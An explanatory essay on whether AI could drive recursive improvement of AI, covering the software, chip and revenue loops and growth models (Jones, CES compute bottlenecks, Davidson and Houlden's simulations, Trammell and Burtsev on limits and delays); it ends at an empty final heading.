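# Which channels would drive recursive AI improvement and which would stall

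## How AI could speed up AI development: software, data, chips and money

Recursive AI improvement is a feedback loop in which AI systems help build more capable AI systems, which then do more of that work or do it better. The loop can involve a single program rewriting its own code, or a whole company with its researchers, automated tests, data centres and AI agents (models that act through software tools over many steps). *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines the process only by whether the improvements from one cycle add to the capacity for further improvement.

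A capable AI system can help create a more capable one through seven channels. It can find better algorithms, improve the training data, or rewrite the scaffold (the prompts, tools, memory and control code around a model). It can train a successor directly. It can also help design better chips or produce more of them, and it can earn revenue that buys more computing power, or compute. AI companies already use several of these channels every day. AI systems now write most of the code at the companies that build them, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), a policy paper with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft.

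### Good's argument

The mathematician I. J. Good set out the classic argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better machines than people can. He concluded that "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'", which would leave human intelligence far behind.

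Good's premises don't guarantee an intelligence explosion. Suppose, consistent with those premises, that every machine designs a better successor, but each improvement is half the size of the one before. Capability then rises by 1, by a half, by a quarter and so on, and the total gain never reaches 2, however many generations follow. Ord (2026) notes in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that Good's original passage only implies that the design step repeats. The passage also doesn't specify how large each step is or how long it takes.

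*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons why the explosion may not follow. The first is diminishing returns. As researchers use up the easier ideas, each further improvement takes more effort, and in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, steady progress has required ever more research. The second is a bottleneck, an input that the AI's intelligence cannot replace. For example, chips must be physically etched after they are designed, and nobody knows whether a new training method works until it has been tested, which takes compute. Chan and colleagues add tasks that resist automation and processes that take a long time.

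In another respect, Good's requirement was too strict. A system can contribute to its successor before it surpasses people at everything, so a weak loop can start long before anyone builds an ultraintelligent machine.

### How developers make a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time. It is a large neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a vast set of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers build frontier models in stages, and AI can help with each stage.

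Developers start with data, mostly text and code from the internet, and discard the low-quality part. An existing model can do this filtering, and can also create synthetic data by rewriting bad pages or writing new text and exercises. One reason to try this is the limited supply of human text. Chan and colleagues cite a projection that internet data will grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the current rate of progress.

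In pretraining, the next stage, the network predicts the next fragment of a text and an optimisation procedure shifts the weights slightly to reduce the error. This is repeated many times on thousands of chips. AI speeds up this stage mainly by improving algorithms. Ord lists early cases: a 2016 system that found better optimisation procedures for training networks, and a 2022 system that found a more efficient way to multiply matrices, the operation that makes up most of the computation in a training run. He also distinguishes between using a better pretraining method to produce the same model sooner and using it to produce a more capable model.

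The usual measure of such gains is algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability. If a new method matches the old result with half the compute, efficiency has doubled. In an example from Cunningham and colleagues, the training time needed to match the prediction error of GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5 times a year. The measure is convenient because it expresses very different innovations as one number. However, it is less informative about abilities that no earlier model had with any amount of compute, and a gain measured on a small, old model may not carry over to a large, new one.

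After pretraining, developers refine the model in a stage called post-training. Much of this is now reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a verifier judges the attempt, and training makes successful kinds of attempt more likely. The verifier can be a test suite, a proof checker, a physical measurement or another model, so AI can supply the tasks, the attempts and sometimes the judgments. This works fastest in mathematics and programming, where a check takes seconds. In biology, checking an attempt may require a slow, noisy experiment. Improvements increasingly come from post-training, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, which cites that year's International AI Safety Report.

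Next, engineers put the finished model into a scaffold, which turns a model that answers once into an agent that can read files, run programs and try again. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, calls the scaffold a harness and notes that anyone, including the agent, can inspect and edit it. Editing the scaffold doesn't change the model's weights, so a new version can be ready almost immediately.

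The last step is deployment, when the company sells access to the model and also uses it for its own research, which starts the next round. By then, an agent may take over whole stages of the work, choosing the data, launching the training run and testing the result. This is the direct training channel. In its most advanced form, agents design and train their own successors, which Chen and colleagues, borrowing Anthropic's phrase, describe as "closing the loop". Nearly all the research they surveyed stops well short of that, with an automatic signal guiding the improvement and people still auditing the outcome.

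### Three loops and their delays

Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) sort most of these channels into three loops in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*. In the software loop, AI improves algorithms, data, scaffolds and other techniques, and the improved AI continues the work. In the chip technology loop, AI takes over the intellectual work of firms such as Nvidia (which designs AI chips), TSMC (which manufactures them) and ASML (which builds the machines that print their circuits), so the same number of factories produces better chips. In the chip production loop, AI and robots mine raw materials and build and run the factories, so the quantity of chips grows.

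The loops differ most in their delays. Davidson and colleagues put the main lag in the software loop at about three months, the time it takes to train a new leading model; post-training takes much less. They expect a lag of many months for chip technology, because a factory can start on a new design within weeks but has to make many of the better chips before they matter. They base a rough estimate of how long the industry needs to produce as many chips as already exist on Nvidia's AI chip revenue, which had doubled about every twelve months. A developer could shorten the wait by giving frontier training a larger share of the new chips. The lag for chip production is years, because it requires building new factories.

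They expect automation to arrive in the same order. Software research comes first because it is entirely digital, and AI companies have direct access to their own workflows and can generate the data to automate them. Chip research comes next. It is also largely intellectual, but much of the skill passes from master to apprentice inside firms that do not develop AI, the tasks are more varied, and feedback depends on physical experiments. Chip production comes last because it needs capable robots, and robotics has advanced slowly. This order applies to full automation; AI already assists chip designers.

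The three loops would reinforce one another, since a new chip makes room for software written to suit it. The title therefore refers to three explosions, one from software alone, one from software and chip technology, and one that needs all three loops. Those who proposed this division concede that it is somewhat arbitrary. For instance, chip design takes much less time than research on ASML's printing machines, although both belong to chip technology.

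Ord calls the time for one trip around a loop its generation time. His examples range from seconds for a better scaffold, to months for better pretraining, to decades for a successor to the extreme ultraviolet light that ASML's most advanced machines use to print chips. Davidson and colleagues expect AI to automate the quickest components first, and expect the resulting progress to speed up the slower ones. Ord agrees that AI may cut generation times substantially, but he expects each to have a minimum. He adds that the very fast loops cover only a tiny part of what makes an AI system better at research (redesigning an agent's scaffold, for example, leaves its model unchanged), and that they would soon run out of gains if the rest did not improve.

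This scheme has no separate loop for money, but Cunningham and colleagues include one in which more capable models earn more revenue, which pays for the compute and data used to produce still more capable models. They think this is clearly already happening at individual companies. This loop differs from the others because the AI doesn't have to do any research, only be worth paying for. A single company can also expand quickly by buying chips that would otherwise have gone to someone else, but the industry as a whole has to wait for factories to produce more.

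### Three uses of compute

"More compute" can mean more training, experimental or inference compute. Training compute produces the models that a company releases. Experimental compute tests research ideas in runs whose models are not released. Inference compute runs finished models, for customers or for the company's own research.

Cunningham and colleagues cite Josh You's estimate that final training runs took only about 10 per cent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, and experiments took the other 90 per cent. They found no public figures for the inference compute that AI companies devote to research. This gap matters because an automated workforce would run on that compute.

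Chan and colleagues have estimated how large an AI research workforce could be. OpenAI has enough inference compute to generate roughly 10 trillion tokens (word fragments) a day. On a set of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours. If each run counts as a day's work, that compute could provide 20 million researcher-days of work per day, or between 2 million and 200 million with a tenfold margin of error either way. By comparison, frontier companies employ thousands of human researchers. The calculation assumes AI systems as good as top human experts that cost no more to run than today's models, and it doesn't account for the chips so many researchers would need to test their ideas.

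That omission matters most in the software loop, where the number of chips is fixed and AI researchers compete with experiments for them. Better software partly eases this trade-off. If models take less compute to run, the same chips can run more AI researchers, and if models take less compute to train, the same chips can produce a more capable one. How far labour can substitute for experiments is one of the least settled questions in the subject.

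### Help, automation and acceleration

Much of the confusion about recursive improvement comes from treating four different conditions as one.

AI can help with research, and economists call the factor by which it raises staff output or speed "uplift". By Anthropic's own measurements, which Chan and colleagues cite, AI completed 1 per cent of the company's research and development work with only high-level human supervision in March 2026 and 26 per cent in August. This fast change in who does the work does not by itself establish a sustained process of improvement, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* stresses.

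Full automation means AI does all of the research. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish it from automatability, the point at which AI can make improvements at least as good as human researchers' at the same cost. A company might pass that point and still keep its human researchers because of regulation or slow adoption.

Automation would probably speed up progress, but perhaps only once. In an invented example, a company's researchers double algorithmic efficiency every twelve months, and full automation cuts this to three. Each doubling lets the same chips run twice as many automated researchers. If each doubling also requires two and a half times the effort of the last, the next takes 3.75 months, the one after takes 4.7, and progress slows back towards its old pace. If each requires only one and a half times the effort, the next takes 2.25 months, the one after takes 1.7, and progress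 keeps getting faster without any more chips or staff.

Only the second case is a self-sustaining acceleration, which Cunningham and colleagues define as one where AI systems are enough to accelerate progress without any growth in outside inputs such as human labour and training compute. In their simplest model, this happens when a 1 per cent gain in efficiency raises the rate of further gains by more than 1 per cent. Full automation does not guarantee a self-sustaining acceleration. The definition does not strictly require full automation either, since a fixed number of people could remain at work throughout.

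"Intelligence explosion" is a looser term. Cunningham and colleagues reserve it for the mathematical case in which capability goes to infinity in finite time. Chan and colleagues use it for an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of progress into months or less, which is the more useful sense for anyone concerned with what actually happens. They think a software-driven explosion requires self-sustaining acceleration. Davidson and colleagues disagree, and would count it as an explosion if replacing people with AI made progress fast enough, even if the pace never rose again.

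Few people in this debate doubt that AI already speeds up parts of AI research. They disagree about whether the gains can outpace the growing difficulty of finding new ideas and the limits of compute, data and time. Chan and colleagues find preliminary evidence that software improvements alone could do this, while Cunningham and colleagues calculate that the feedback loops are still too weak to sustain an acceleration, though they appear to be strengthening. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports that AI researchers remain divided on whether an intelligence explosion is possible at all.

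## Growth models of the software loop

Most recent models of the software loop start from an equation that the economist Charles I. Jones published in 1995 to describe technologies that get harder to improve as they advance. In his account, technology had kept growing exponentially only because the population, and so the number of researchers, did too. In a software loop, the extra labour comes instead from gains in efficiency, which let the same chips run more AI researchers. The models are meant to show whether this labour grows fast enough to make up for the increasing difficulty of the work.

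### The condition for acceleration

In the Jones model, researchers improve a technology at the rate

rate of improvement = δ · L^λ · A^(1−β)

A is the level of the technology, here algorithmic efficiency, and L is the amount of research labour. The constant δ sets how productive each researcher is.

The exponent λ, which lies between 0 and 1, measures how well research divides among more people. At λ = 1, twice as many researchers make twice as much progress in a month. At λ = 0.6 they make only about 1.5 times as much (2^0.6), because they duplicate one another's work and have to coordinate. Economists call this "stepping on toes". The exponent β, which is greater than 0, measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, an effect called "fishing out".

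Dividing by A turns the rate of improvement into a growth rate:

growth rate = δ · L^λ · A^(−β)

If the staff stays the same size, the growth rate falls as A rises. At β = 0.5, each doubling of efficiency cuts the growth rate by 29 per cent. To keep growth steady, a company has to hire enough researchers that L^λ rises as fast as A^β. Efficiency then grows by λ/β per cent for each 1 per cent increase in research labour. This ratio, r, is called the returns to research, and is roughly the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Economists can estimate r from past data by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research effort, but the estimates so far are consistent with values both above and below 1.

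Now suppose that AI does all the research, and does it as well as people. The company has a fixed stock of compute, C. When efficiency doubles, this compute runs twice as many AI researchers, so L = C · A. Putting this into the equation gives

growth rate = δ · C^λ · A^(λ−β)

If λ is larger than β, or equivalently r > 1, the new researchers more than make up for ideas getting harder to find, and growth speeds up. Growth slows down if λ is smaller than β and stays at a constant rate if they are equal. More compute raises the growth rate at every level of efficiency, but C doesn't appear in the exponent of A, so a one-time purchase of chips cannot turn a slowing loop into an accelerating one.

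If β = 0.5 and r = 1.2, λ is 0.6 and the exponent of A is 0.1. Ten doublings of efficiency, a factor of 1,024, then multiply the growth rate by 1,024^0.1, which is 2. If r is 0.8 instead, λ is 0.4, the exponent is −0.1, and the same ten doublings halve the growth rate.

If the first doubling takes three months, all ten take 22 months at r = 1.2 and 42 months at r = 0.8, a smaller difference than one might expect. A human staff of fixed size that started at the same pace would need almost 19 years. Whether r is slightly above or below 1 therefore matters less for the first thousandfold gain than whether AI labour grows with efficiency at all. It matters much more later, because at r = 1.2 the doublings shorten so quickly that infinitely many fit into 45 months, while at r = 0.8 they keep getting longer.

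Mathematicians call such a point, where a quantity goes to infinity in finite time, a singularity. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a real process to reach one, since something outside the model would stop it first. (He also uses r for a different quantity, 1 + λ − β, which exceeds 1 under the same condition.) He says this model describes an explosion of labour more than of intelligence, because AI researchers become cheaper and more numerous but no cleverer. He treats it as something of a lower bound, since AI could also work on making itself smarter.

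### Adding up the loops

Cunningham and colleagues restate the condition without relying on Jones's equation. They draw an arrow from each input to whatever it helps to produce. The strength of an arrow is its elasticity, the percentage change in the output when the input rises by 1 per cent and the other inputs stay the same. A feedback loop is a path of arrows from efficiency back to the rate at which efficiency improves.

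The elasticities along a loop multiply, because a change passes through each arrow in turn. For example, if 1 per cent more efficiency makes a model 0.8 per cent more capable, and 1 per cent more capability raises the rate of improvement by 0.5 per cent, the loop has a strength of 0.4. The strengths of separate loops add. Progress accelerates if the total exceeds 1, because the rate of improvement then grows by a larger percentage than efficiency does.

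Their basic model has two loops. The first runs directly from efficiency to further improvement and reflects how much past discoveries help or hinder the next ones. Its strength in the Jones model is 1 − β. The second, which they call the core feedback loop, runs through the capabilities of AI researchers and has strength λ if AI labour grows in proportion to efficiency. In the example above, the two strengths add up to 0.5 + 0.6 = 1.1 at r = 1.2 and 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9 at r = 0.8, so both versions of the condition give the same answer.

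The newer version is more useful when the elasticities change over time. Suppose that training has two necessary steps, each of which takes half the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI reduced that step's compute to zero, training would become only twice as efficient. The loop would be strong at first and weaken as the other step came to use most of the compute. Some components also have little room to improve. If a kernel, a low-level program that runs calculations on a chip, is already 50 per cent efficient, its efficiency can at most double. Cunningham and colleagues think it very likely that AI will help with some parts of model training more than others, and that this is likely to cause "growth spurts", in which progress accelerates and then stalls. They expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, as in making a finished model run faster, and less in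 the design of new architectures.

The loop could also accelerate without models getting better at most other work, because it needs only the abilities that help find better algorithms. Ord similarly argues that even unlimited compute might leave today's architectures weak in fields where no program can rate the quality of an answer.

### Cheaper researchers and better ones

In the Jones model, enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. Tadepalli (2026) finds this implausible in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, because it would mean that enough first-year computer science students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

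He divides research into many tasks, only some of which AI can do. Capability is the share of tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is the amount of research it does on those tasks per unit of compute. The tasks complement one another, so extra work on one only partly makes up for a shortage on another. If efficiency alone improves, the tasks that still need people limit total output. With half the tasks automated and unlimited compute to run them, output would reach at most about six times what the human staff could produce alone, given his formula and his estimate of how well tasks substitute for each other. If capability alone improves, the fixed stock of compute is spread over more tasks, so each gets less.

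As a result, the model has two values of r, one for efficiency and one for capability, and both must exceed 1. The model never reaches full automation, but progress can still accelerate without limit if the share of tasks only people can do shrinks fast enough.

Tadepalli's central estimates are 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency. He then ran a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats the calculation many times with each uncertain input drawn at random from a range. The loop sustained itself in 49 per cent of the draws, and efficiency was the weaker side in 80 per cent. The largest source of uncertainty was how fast efficiency has been improving, for which existing estimates differ tenfold. Knowing that rate would resolve 45 per cent of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, compared with 24 per cent for all the other inputs together. An explosion occurred in none of the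 fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress and in 85 per cent of the fifth with the fastest. The 49 per cent figure does not account for shortages of compute for training or experiments.

### How far an explosion could go

Even if r starts above 1, it may not stay there. Davidson and Tom Houlden simulated the whole course of a software explosion in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). (Forethought is a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI.) Their simulation starts when AI replaces each human researcher at a company with 30 equally capable systems that think 30 times as fast, a 900-fold increase in research labour. Compute stays constant. Software then doubles repeatedly, and the time each doubling takes follows from the one before:

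next doubling time = last doubling time × 2^(p(1/r − 1))

The exponent is negative when r is above 1, so each doubling takes less time than the last. The other parameter, p, is the number of times the pace of progress doubles when parallel research labour doubles. It is smaller than λ because research has two inputs, labour and compute for experiments, and only labour grows.

Davidson and Houlden drew four inputs at random from these ranges:

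| Input | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress from full automation | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| Returns to research (r) at the start | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Distance to the ceiling on software, in years of AI progress at recent rates | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| Returns to parallel labour (p) | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The model assumes that software had recently been doubling every three months, where a doubling is any improvement as useful as having twice as many researchers working in parallel. At the median speed-up, the first doubling after automation therefore takes about 11 days.

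The ceiling exists because a given amount of compute can do only so much, however good the software. To estimate how far away it is, they compare the roughly 10^28 calculations needed to train such an AI with the roughly 10^24 that a human brain performs in a lifetime of learning. Allowing for uncertainty, they think AI training could become between a hundred and a million times more efficient before it matched the brain. They add another four to ten orders of magnitude for improvements beyond the brain, such as more and better training data. In the simulation, r falls by a fixed amount with every doubling and reaches zero at the ceiling. Starting from 1.2, it drops below 1 after a sixth of the distance, and progress slows from then on.

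Davidson and Houlden's simulation gives about a 60 per cent chance that at least three years of AI progress would fit into one year, and about a 20 per cent chance that at least ten would. A year of progress here means the recent yearly progress from compute and software combined. They attribute half of that to software, so three years of AI progress from software alone would require six years of software progress at the old pace.

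Critics object that the mathematics is much more precise than the evidence behind it. For example, Davidson and Houlden put the gain from better-quality training data at between 3 and 300 times, but give no argument that rules out 3,000. Several of their figures for the initial speed-up come from guesses by small numbers of AI researchers. For r, they started with a measured value of 1.4 for computer vision, then made five adjustments that took it up to about 4 and back down to 1.2.

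The paper concedes much of this, calling its model a back-of-the-envelope calculation, warning of "garbage in, garbage out", and asking readers to take at most one significant figure seriously. It expresses more confidence in the broad pattern, which is that progress averaged over a year could easily be more than 3 times as fast as before and might be more than 10 times as fast, but won't be 30 times as fast without a major change of paradigm. In reply to critics, Davidson argues that the model is only four lines of code and that stating every input lets readers replace the ones they reject. When a reader questioned the upper limit on gains beyond the brain, he raised it from 10 to 16 orders of magnitude. The chance of ten years' progress in one year rose by about ten percentage points, while the chance of three years' progress hardly changed.

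This is a good reason to write the assumptions down, but it doesn't make them better supported. A simple calculation shows that the guess about the initial speed-up matters most. Suppose the pace jumped when automation arrived and then stayed constant for a year. Three years of progress in that year would need an initial speed-up of at least 6, and 60 per cent of the range that Davidson and Houlden chose (on the logarithmic scale from which they sampled) lies above that. Ten years of progress would need a speed-up of at least 20, and 17 per cent of the range lies above that, although in some of those cases the ceiling would be too close to allow so much progress. The simulation's headline figures are therefore close to what the guess about the initial speed-up implies by itself, and are weak evidence about whether the loop would sustain its own acceleration.

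In another version of the simulation, AI's contribution builds up gradually over five years, and r and the distance to the ceiling are set higher because the simulation starts earlier. The chance of ten years' progress in one year rises to 32 per cent, an increase Forethought attributes to these more aggressive inputs.

### Limits to parallel research

A value of λ below 1 allows for some duplicated effort but puts no limit on how much a larger workforce can achieve. At λ = 0.6, a million times as many researchers make about 4,000 times as much progress per month, whatever tools they have. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, argues that there must be a limit. If every engineer alive joined a robot factory today, its productivity still wouldn't double in ten minutes, because they would need several successive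 rounds of finding, installing and testing improvements.

Trammell, who heads economics at the research organisation Epoch AI, adds what he calls parallelization technology, meaning the tools and methods that let researchers divide work, do it simultaneously and combine the results. One example is Anthropic's software for running teams of AI agents. Whichever is scarcer, researchers or this technology, then limits useful research effort.

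If this technology improves at least as fast as the supply of researchers grows, the usual condition on r still holds. If it improves more slowly than that but faster than the technology the researchers are working on, an explosion still happens but takes longer. If it improves only fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once but not keep raising it. In this model, r > 1 is necessary for an explosion but no longer sufficient.

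Trammell sees two reasons for a limit in AI research. First, training runs contain calculations that must wait for earlier ones, so more chips allow more runs but don't make any single run arbitrarily short. Second, a million AI researchers are useful only if they can find a million different things worth doing and learn from one another's results.

AI researchers may be much easier to coordinate than people, because a new copy can start with everything its predecessors knew. Trammell expects this to bring a large one-time gain. He also notes that AI systems may speed up research by becoming smarter, and his limit applies only to increasing their number. He claims only that almost nobody has measured this limit, not that it will prevent or even delay an explosion. An experiment could give larger and larger groups of agents the same well-defined problem, such as training a small language model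 more efficiently, and record when additional agents stop helping.

### Delays around the loop

The Jones equation also treats feedback as instantaneous, when in fact an improvement has to be tested and built into a new system before it can help with research. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, adds this delay. He describes the loop with a reproduction number, similar to the one that epidemiologists use for the number of new infections each infection causes:

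R = χ · a / σ

Here a is the amount by which a gain in AI's research ability could raise the productivity of later research, χ is the fraction of that gain that survives review, testing and integration, and σ is the rate at which further progress gets harder. A small improvement leads to larger ones in later development cycles if R is above 1, and its effect fades if R is below 1. In the simple Jones case, with capability measured as the logarithm of efficiency and χ equal to 1, a equals λ and σ equals β, so R equals r.

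The delay limits the speed of amplification but doesn't change this threshold. However much research a company does, an extra improvement can't grow by more than a factor of R in each cycle. In Burtsev's notation, the maximum growth rate is ln(R)/τ, where τ is the cycle length. With R = 1.2, an extra improvement can at most about double in a year if the cycle is three months, or grow almost ninefold if it is one month. The effect is weak just above the threshold, so a company could cross it without noticing. A company could also think it has crossed the threshold when it hasn't, because a large budget can produce fast progress while R remains below 1.

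Burtsev, like Davidson and Houlden, includes a frontier that progress approaches but can't pass. In his reference case, σ doubles by the time capability is halfway to the frontier. If R began at 1.5 and the usable feedback (χ · a) stayed the same, R would fall to 1 a third of the way to the frontier and to 0.75 at the halfway point. The self-amplifying phase would end well before the frontier, unless a scientific advance moved the frontier. Burtsev doesn't estimate how likely any of this is.

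He also shows that a loop can run through several companies. If two companies each have a reproduction number of 0.7 on their own, and each also picks up improvements from the other with a strength of 0.4, the combined number is 1.1, and the pair amplifies improvements that neither could sustain alone. A measurement made inside one company would not detect this amplification.

Ord draws the stronger conclusion that the delay rules out a singularity. In the Jones model, any growth that keeps outpacing an exponential also reaches infinity in finite time, but Ord shows that this is an artifact of the equation. If every trip around the loop takes at least some minimum time, only finitely many trips fit into any finite period, and each adds a finite amount. Growth can still be far faster than exponential.

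A singularity requires the generation time to shrink towards zero quickly enough that infinitely many trips around the loop fit into a finite period. Ord uses an example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, in which computers double in speed after two years and AI researchers running on them do the next round of work in half the time. The following doublings take one year, six months, three months and so on, so all of them happen within four years. If generation times shrink like this, even a fixed gain from each trip is enough for a singularity.

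Ord thinks generation times can't approach zero, so he considers a different course plausible. Growth would speed up as AI replaces people and generation times shrink, settle at a much faster exponential rate once generation times can't get any shorter, and level off as the remaining gains run out. Davidson and Houlden tested the effect of having to retrain models, and their results changed by no more than two percentage points. But they assumed that training runs keep getting shorter whenever progress speeds up, with no minimum, which Ord thinks is unlikely.

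Ord also argues that a singularity depends on how the process behaves at every later level of capability, so a value of r above 1 over a few years is evidence for one but can't confirm it, and a value below 1 can't rule it out. He suggests also measuring how r changes over time and how far generation times can fall. A one-time speedup would matter too, because if AI made research ten times as fast and the pace then held steady, each year would still bring a decade of progress at the human rate.

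## Growth models that join software, compute, chips and revenue

The Jones model has a single research input, labour, so in the model a company with enough AI researchers can progress at any pace. In practice, those researchers also need chips to test their ideas. If chips stay scarce, a loop that would otherwise accelerate can stall, but it can recover if better AI leads to better chips or earns the money to buy more.

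### A ceiling on the pace of research

Economists often describe two inputs that can partly replace each other with a CES production function (CES stands for constant elasticity of substitution). Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a research note by Davidson, applies it to AI research. With equal weights on compute, K, and research labour, L, the formula is

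pace of progress = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Compute (K), labour (L) and the pace all equal 1 today. The parameter ρ measures how easily labour can replace compute, and the elasticity of substitution is 1/(1 − ρ). When ρ is below 0, the two inputs are complements and the scarcer one limits the pace. If compute stays at 1 while labour grows without limit, L^ρ approaches 0 and the pace approaches 2^(−1/ρ). At ρ = −0.2, that limit is 2^5, or 32 times today's pace.

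| ρ | Elasticity of substitution | Pace with 10 times the labour | Pace with 1,000 times the labour | Pace with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3.2 | 32 | no limit |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 3.0 | 18 | 1,024 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| −0.5 | 0.67 | 2.3 | 3.8 | 4 |
| −1 | 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |

The ceiling applies however clever or fast the AI researchers are, because the formula treats cleverness and speed as more labour.

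A software loop can stall long before its pace nears the ceiling. At the start, 1 per cent more labour raises the pace by 0.5 per cent, but at ρ = −0.2 that gain falls to 0.2 per cent once labour has grown a thousandfold. With the fishing-out effect from the Jones model (β = 0.3), each 1 per cent gain in efficiency supplies 1 per cent more AI labour but also slows progress by 0.3 per cent. Progress therefore speeds up only while 1 per cent more labour adds more than 0.3 per cent to the pace. At ρ = −0.2, the acceleration ends once efficiency has risen about 70-fold, when progress is only 1.5 times as fast as at the start. At ρ = 0, labour's contribution would stay at 0.5 per cent and the acceleration would continue.

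### The compute objection and its replies

The objection to a software-only explosion is that ideas have to be tested in experiments, which need compute. A larger or cleverer workforce can plan the experiments better, but once the plans are as good as they can be, the supply of compute limits progress. As ideas get harder to find, each one takes more experiments, and progress slows.

Researchers at Epoch AI quantified this argument using an elasticity of 0.7 from American manufacturing, which corresponds to a ρ of about −0.4 and a ceiling of about 6. They concluded that a software-only explosion would end before efficiency had improved tenfold. Davidson says he isn't sure how they got that figure. They may have calculated the stall point, since with β = 0.3 and ρ = −0.4 the acceleration ends after an eightfold gain.

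Davidson's replies in the Forethought note vary in strength, but several give reasons to distrust the estimate of ρ borrowed from economics. Economists usually estimate ρ from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varies by a factor of about two, whereas an intelligence explosion would change it by many orders of magnitude. The data also measure the effect of more workers, not of smarter or faster ones. Estimates over longer periods tend to be closer to zero, perhaps because firms eventually find production methods that suit whichever input is plentiful. Factories may need decades to do that, but Davidson thinks fast AI researchers could reorganise their work in days or weeks.

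He also thinks the ceilings are too low. He considers a maximum speed-up below 10 implausible because unlimited brilliant researchers could run smaller experiments, stop unpromising ones early and optimise every part of the system. This is a judgment informed by conversations with AI researchers, and he grants that a sceptic could accept a low maximum.

Another reply is that AI can improve by several routes, and only one of them has to avoid the bottleneck. If large experiments are too expensive, AI researchers could work on scaffolds or data instead. This would help only if the cheaper routes produced enough improvement, but Ord thinks scaffold improvements soon run out unless the rest of the system improves.

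The most important reply is that software progress reduces the compute each experiment needs. If algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given capability. Labour and experiments then both double, the formula gives twice the pace, and no ceiling applies. A sceptic can answer that the useful experiments are those close in size to the largest training runs, such as those that take 1 per cent of a company's compute. Better algorithms don't let the company run more of these, because each still takes 1 per cent of its compute.

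Davidson responds that this version of the objection implies that algorithmic progress should have slowed over the past decade, which it did not. The largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI compute in that period, so the world could run fewer near-frontier experiments. This evidence is suggestive but not decisive, because the number of AI researchers also grew and may have made up for the shortage. How much the shortage matters depends largely on whether results from small runs still hold in large ones.

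The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt uses different historical evidence to argue against the formula. Over roughly thirteen years, the compute available for AI experiments grew by about eight orders of magnitude, while the human labour in frontier research grew by perhaps three or four. If compute and labour were poor substitutes, one of them should have become a hard bottleneck during that period. The share of company budgets spent on compute should also have shrunk as chips got cheaper, but it hasn't.

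Greenblatt also imagines a world with today's chips but only one AI researcher, who thinks at a tenth of normal speed. Under the formula with a ρ of −0.5, even billions of superintelligent colleagues would make progress only four times as fast as he would alone. Real companies with ordinary human staff already progress far more than four times as fast as he would. Davidson replies that the equal weights describe a company short of both inputs, as today's companies seem to be, while the lone researcher would be short only of labour. He still accepts the historical argument against the simple version of the formula. That argument is weaker if the second input is the number of near-frontier experiments, since that number hasn't risen by orders of magnitude.

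Davidson's best guess is that ρ lies between −0.2 and 0. He gives a 10 to 40 per cent chance that effective training compute (physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) could rise at least 100,000-fold in under a year without more hardware. He also argues that compute would do little to limit progress until AI labour had grown by several orders of magnitude. His formula supports this less than he suggests. With a thousand times the labour, the pace is 32 times today's at ρ = 0 and 10 times at ρ = −0.2. Attempts to estimate the elasticity directly from AI companies' spending have so far been inconclusive.

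### Growth spurts

Inputs other than compute could also be in short supply. Aghion, Jones and Jones (2019) argue in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* that growth may be limited by whatever is essential and hard to improve, rather than by what an economy does well. In their model, this limit can prevent explosive growth even when AI automates the production of ideas.

The same thing can happen inside the software itself. In the earlier example of two necessary training steps, only one of which AI can improve, the compute costs add up. Cunningham and colleagues write this as

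1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

where A is overall efficiency and A₁ and A₂ are the efficiencies of the two steps. AI improves only the second, which uses 90 per cent of the compute at first but a smaller share as it gets cheaper.

To see when this stops an acceleration, suppose that the second step has a β of 0.5 and that a 1 per cent gain in overall efficiency makes AI 1.2 per cent faster at improving that step. If AI helped equally with both steps, the loop would have a total strength of 0.5 + 1.2 = 1.7 and would keep accelerating. If AI helps with only the second, overall progress accelerates until that step's share of the compute has fallen to about 68 per cent, by which point overall efficiency has grown 3.2-fold. Progress then keeps slowing as the total gain approaches its limit of tenfold.

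Improving a component that is already close to its limit also produces only brief growth. A kernel that uses a chip at 90 per cent efficiency, for instance, can get at most about 11 per cent faster.

A stall of this kind could end if AI starts to improve the component holding progress back. Software progress could then come in spurts, so a few months of acceleration would be weak evidence of lasting acceleration unless the gains were spread across the parts of training that use most of the compute.

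### Loops that sustain each other

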